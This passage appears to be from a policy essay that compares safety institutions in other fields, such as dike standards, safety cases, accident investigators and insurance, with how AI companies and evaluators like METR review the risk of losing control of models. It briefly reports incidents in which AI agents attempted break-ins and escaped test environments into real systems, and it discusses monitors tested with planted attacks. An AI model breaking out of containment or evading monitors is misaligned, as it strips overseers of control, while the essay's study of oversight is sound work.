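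Weak evidence can pass a review because the conclusion happens to be correct. METR found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Ratings are also hard to compare if the company changes its thresholds between reviews. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since February. The company could rate the models once against both the old and new thresholds, so that readers can see how much of any change in the ratings comes from the new thresholds.

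How much outsiders can check depends on the terms of their access. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only one document. But 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take them largely on trust.

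Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own view. Otherwise nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be tough. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses those ties. Its criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that it will disagree with the company, but a bank supervisor can also require changes.

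### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must thoroughly review them at least every five years, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A safety case can also hide disaster myopia. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a formality.

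OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. A model's progress triggers these reviews, so they should happen even when no failure has been in the news. It is too early to know how often a review will stop a model.

Anthropic's August report has a similar structure, with eight main claims that together support its rating for misaligned models. One is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. This structure can limit overcorrection because an incident need not count against every claim. A break-in caused by a badly configured test would weaken the claims about containment much more than the claim about covert abilities.

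### Fixed standards for dikes and monitors

After a North Sea flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the country tried to set a level of flood protection that wouldn't depend on memories of the disaster. A government commission asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. He weighed the cost of building them higher against the flood damage this would prevent.

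Suppose a flood would do €20 billion of damage, and raising a dike by 70 centimeters costs €100 million and makes a flood ten times less likely. If the yearly chance of a flood falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, expected damage falls from €20 million to €2 million a year, so the work pays for itself in under six years. Another 70 centimeters would save only €1.8 million a year and take more than 55 years to pay off. The best height depends on costs, damage and how often the sea reaches each level, not on how long ago the last flood was.

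In 1960 the commission recommended that the dikes protecting the most populated part of the coast withstand a storm surge with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. Standards in law since 2017 set a maximum chance of flooding for each stretch of dike, and water authorities must check every stretch at least every 12 years. Each stretch also has a stricter warning level, so engineers can plan repairs before the dike falls below the legal minimum.

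The standards have not fully protected the Dutch from either error. In 1977, after protests that construction was spoiling the riverside landscape, another commission proposed lowering the standard for river dikes from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,250. This may have been a sensible trade-off, but it came during a long quiet period. A fixed standard also did not guarantee the funding to meet it. Work on the rivers still lagged until 1995, when high water forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The dikes held, and parliament passed an emergency law to speed up construction.

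AI companies cannot copy the Dutch calculation yet. Van Dantzig had to extrapolate from less than a century of water levels, but AI companies don't have even a comparable record, and new models come out every few months. A regulator could instead set a minimum standard for a safeguard, such as requiring a monitor to catch at least 99 percent of planted attacks. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that it meets the standard for attacks of that kind. Real attacks may be harder to spot than planted ones, so testers would need to keep inventing new attacks to plant.

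### Deciding in advance when to tighten and relax

A trigger written in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news or to overreact to it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission once set a goal of no more than one significant accident precursor a year. If two had occurred, the agency could not easily have claimed afterward that two were acceptable.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a scale for loss of control over AI in February 2026, with levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (fundamental loss of control). In August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. Having the criteria ready made it easier to judge the incidents calmly, but the rating was still debatable, because Level 2 requires an incident to move beyond the test environment, and these incidents began during tests but affected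 real systems. The scale does not oblige anyone to act when an incident reaches Level 2.

The capability thresholds in safety frameworks oblige a company to act, but the company usually decides for itself whether a model has reached one. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold show why someone outside the company should at least share that decision.

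Few frameworks specify what evidence would justify removing a precaution. Suppose a company reacts to a break-in by requiring human approval whenever an agent contacts an outside system. It could announce at the same time that it will drop the requirement after agents have run for 3 million hours without attempting a break-in. By the earlier calculation for clean records, that would put the rate of attempts below one per million hours with 95 percent confidence. The company would have to restart the count, or at least discount the old hours, when it introduced a very different model. Because the threshold is measured in hours of operation, a period in which agents hardly ran would contribute almost nothing toward it.

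Another way to limit overcorrection is to make emergency measures expire unless someone renews them. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit, and most had ended by the spring of 2022. But Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date can also end a good rule too early, as John Coffee warned about financial reform. Requiring a published review of the evidence before each renewal decision would make it harder to renew a rule out of habit or to let it lapse unnoticed.

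### Investigators who do not write the rules

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to criticize its own rules. For this reason, Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1975. The NTSB investigates air crashes and recommends changes. It cannot impose them, but the department must reply to each recommendation within 90 days. People suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence, which partly separates its investigations from disputes over liability.

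This arrangement can counter both myopia and overcorrection. Investigators keep recommending repairs after the public has forgotten a crash, and they can establish that a frightening failure had a narrow cause. But a full investigation often takes more than a year, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and an AI investigator would probably have to do the same.

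No such body investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess how its models had behaved. IST noted that METR's review would be brief and limited to certain questions, and that METR had said explicitly that it was not a root-cause investigation. IST also found that the companies and the UK institute had disclosed very different amounts of detail about their incidents, which makes the incidents hard to compare.

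The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, briefly gave the United States something closer to an NTSB for computing. It studied major hacks, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. An investigative board needs legal protection as well as expertise, especially once the event that led to its creation is no longer in the news.

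### What an AI company could hold in reserve

Testing time is harder to save up than bank reserves, because a company that skips a week of testing in March cannot use that week in September. It could instead build spare weeks into every release schedule, so testers can investigate worrying findings without asking for a delay. Managers will be tempted to take those weeks back after a few uneventful releases, so the company would need to set a minimum they cannot waive on their own.

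A company could hold computing power in reserve, somewhat as a bank holds money. It could keep 5 percent of its computers on work that it can interrupt, then switch them to investigation after an incident. Investigations can need a lot of computing power. In Anthropic's wide search, an initial scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, and Claude then had to review all of those.

A company could also keep an older, well-tested model in reserve. If a new model failed, the company could move customers back to the old one while it investigated. Customers would lose less, so the company would face less pressure to restart the new model too soon, and it would not have to choose between keeping that model running and shutting everything down.

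Insurance spreads the cost more widely. If a US nuclear accident exceeds a plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute to a fund of about $16 billion, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. AI developers have no equivalent. But insurers can also neglect a risk before a disaster and overcorrect afterward. Before September 11, 2001, they commonly covered terrorism at no extra charge, and after the attacks many refused to cover it. Congress responded with a three-year federal program in 2002 and had extended it four times by 2019.

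Precursor scores could keep premiums steadier. The invented company has had no losses, so an insurer that looked only at past losses might charge it very little. An insurer that used the company's near misses would start from an expected loss of $240 million a year.

### Which designs have a track record

| Design | Use in other fields | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor scoring | US nuclear plants since 1979 | Only proposed; METR grades severity |
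| Confidential reporting | US aviation since 1976 | Legal duties for the gravest incidents, but little for near misses |
| Reviews on fixed dates | British offshore oil, Dutch dikes | Anthropic since 2025 |
| Safety cases | British offshore oil since the 1990s | OpenAI since 2026 |
| Fixed probability standards | Dutch dikes since 1960 | Only proposed |
| Preset triggers | US nuclear plants, Dutch dikes | Common for tightening, rare for relaxing |
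| Expiry dates | Emergency laws | A few short pauses by companies |
| Separate investigators | US transportation | Limited reviews by invitation |
| Reserves | Spanish banks | Only proposed |

A long record does not prove that a design worked. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft and crew training also improved. Of the designs in the table, only the Spanish reserves have been tested by comparing similar organizations with more and less of the same protection. That test measured lending, not the accuracy of beliefs about risk.

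### Objections to steady rules

Any rule that limits sudden changes can preserve a bad estimate. Suppose an incident raises a company's risk estimate from 1 to 3 percent, and its rule closes a quarter of the remaining gap between its precautions and the new estimate every three months. After a year, the precautions still match a risk of only 2.4 percent. If 3 percent was correct, the company had too little protection all year. If the incident was a false alarm and the estimate returns to 1 percent after three months, the precautions will have risen only to the level suited to a 1.5 percent risk.

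Since too little protection against a catastrophe is usually the worse mistake, a company could tighten precautions at once and relax them slowly. But repeated false alarms would then make precautions steadily stricter, so the precautions need expiry dates. New test results should be able to change a risk estimate quickly in either direction, while a few more months without an incident should have little effect.

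A yearly or half-yearly review schedule seems slow for technology that changes this fast. Anthropic's August report covered models as of July 15, and METR published its reviews on October 20 and November 5. Companies could add a review whenever they train a much more capable model or their agents' total hours double. If reviews are too frequent, however, evaluators will have only a few days for each and will end up checking paperwork.

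Cotra objects more fundamentally that the science of losing control of AI is so immature that companies' claims are too vague to verify and nobody can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months. On this view, a precursor score could give a guess more authority than it deserves. She would rather have outsiders produce and publish much more evidence first. Incident reports and near-miss records would supply some of that evidence, so they are worth having even if nobody can score them well yet. Fixed probability standards and insurance premiums depend much more on accurate numbers.

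The hardest objection to answer is that competition weakens voluntary rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and had made other costly choices for safety, such as strict biological filters. He may be right on both points, but a rule that a company can change whenever it becomes expensive will not keep its precautions steady.

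A law that applies to every developer removes some of this pressure. But California fines companies that break their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility too. Legislators could set the minimum requirements themselves, as the Dutch parliament does for dikes, but they would have to revise them far more often than every 12 years.
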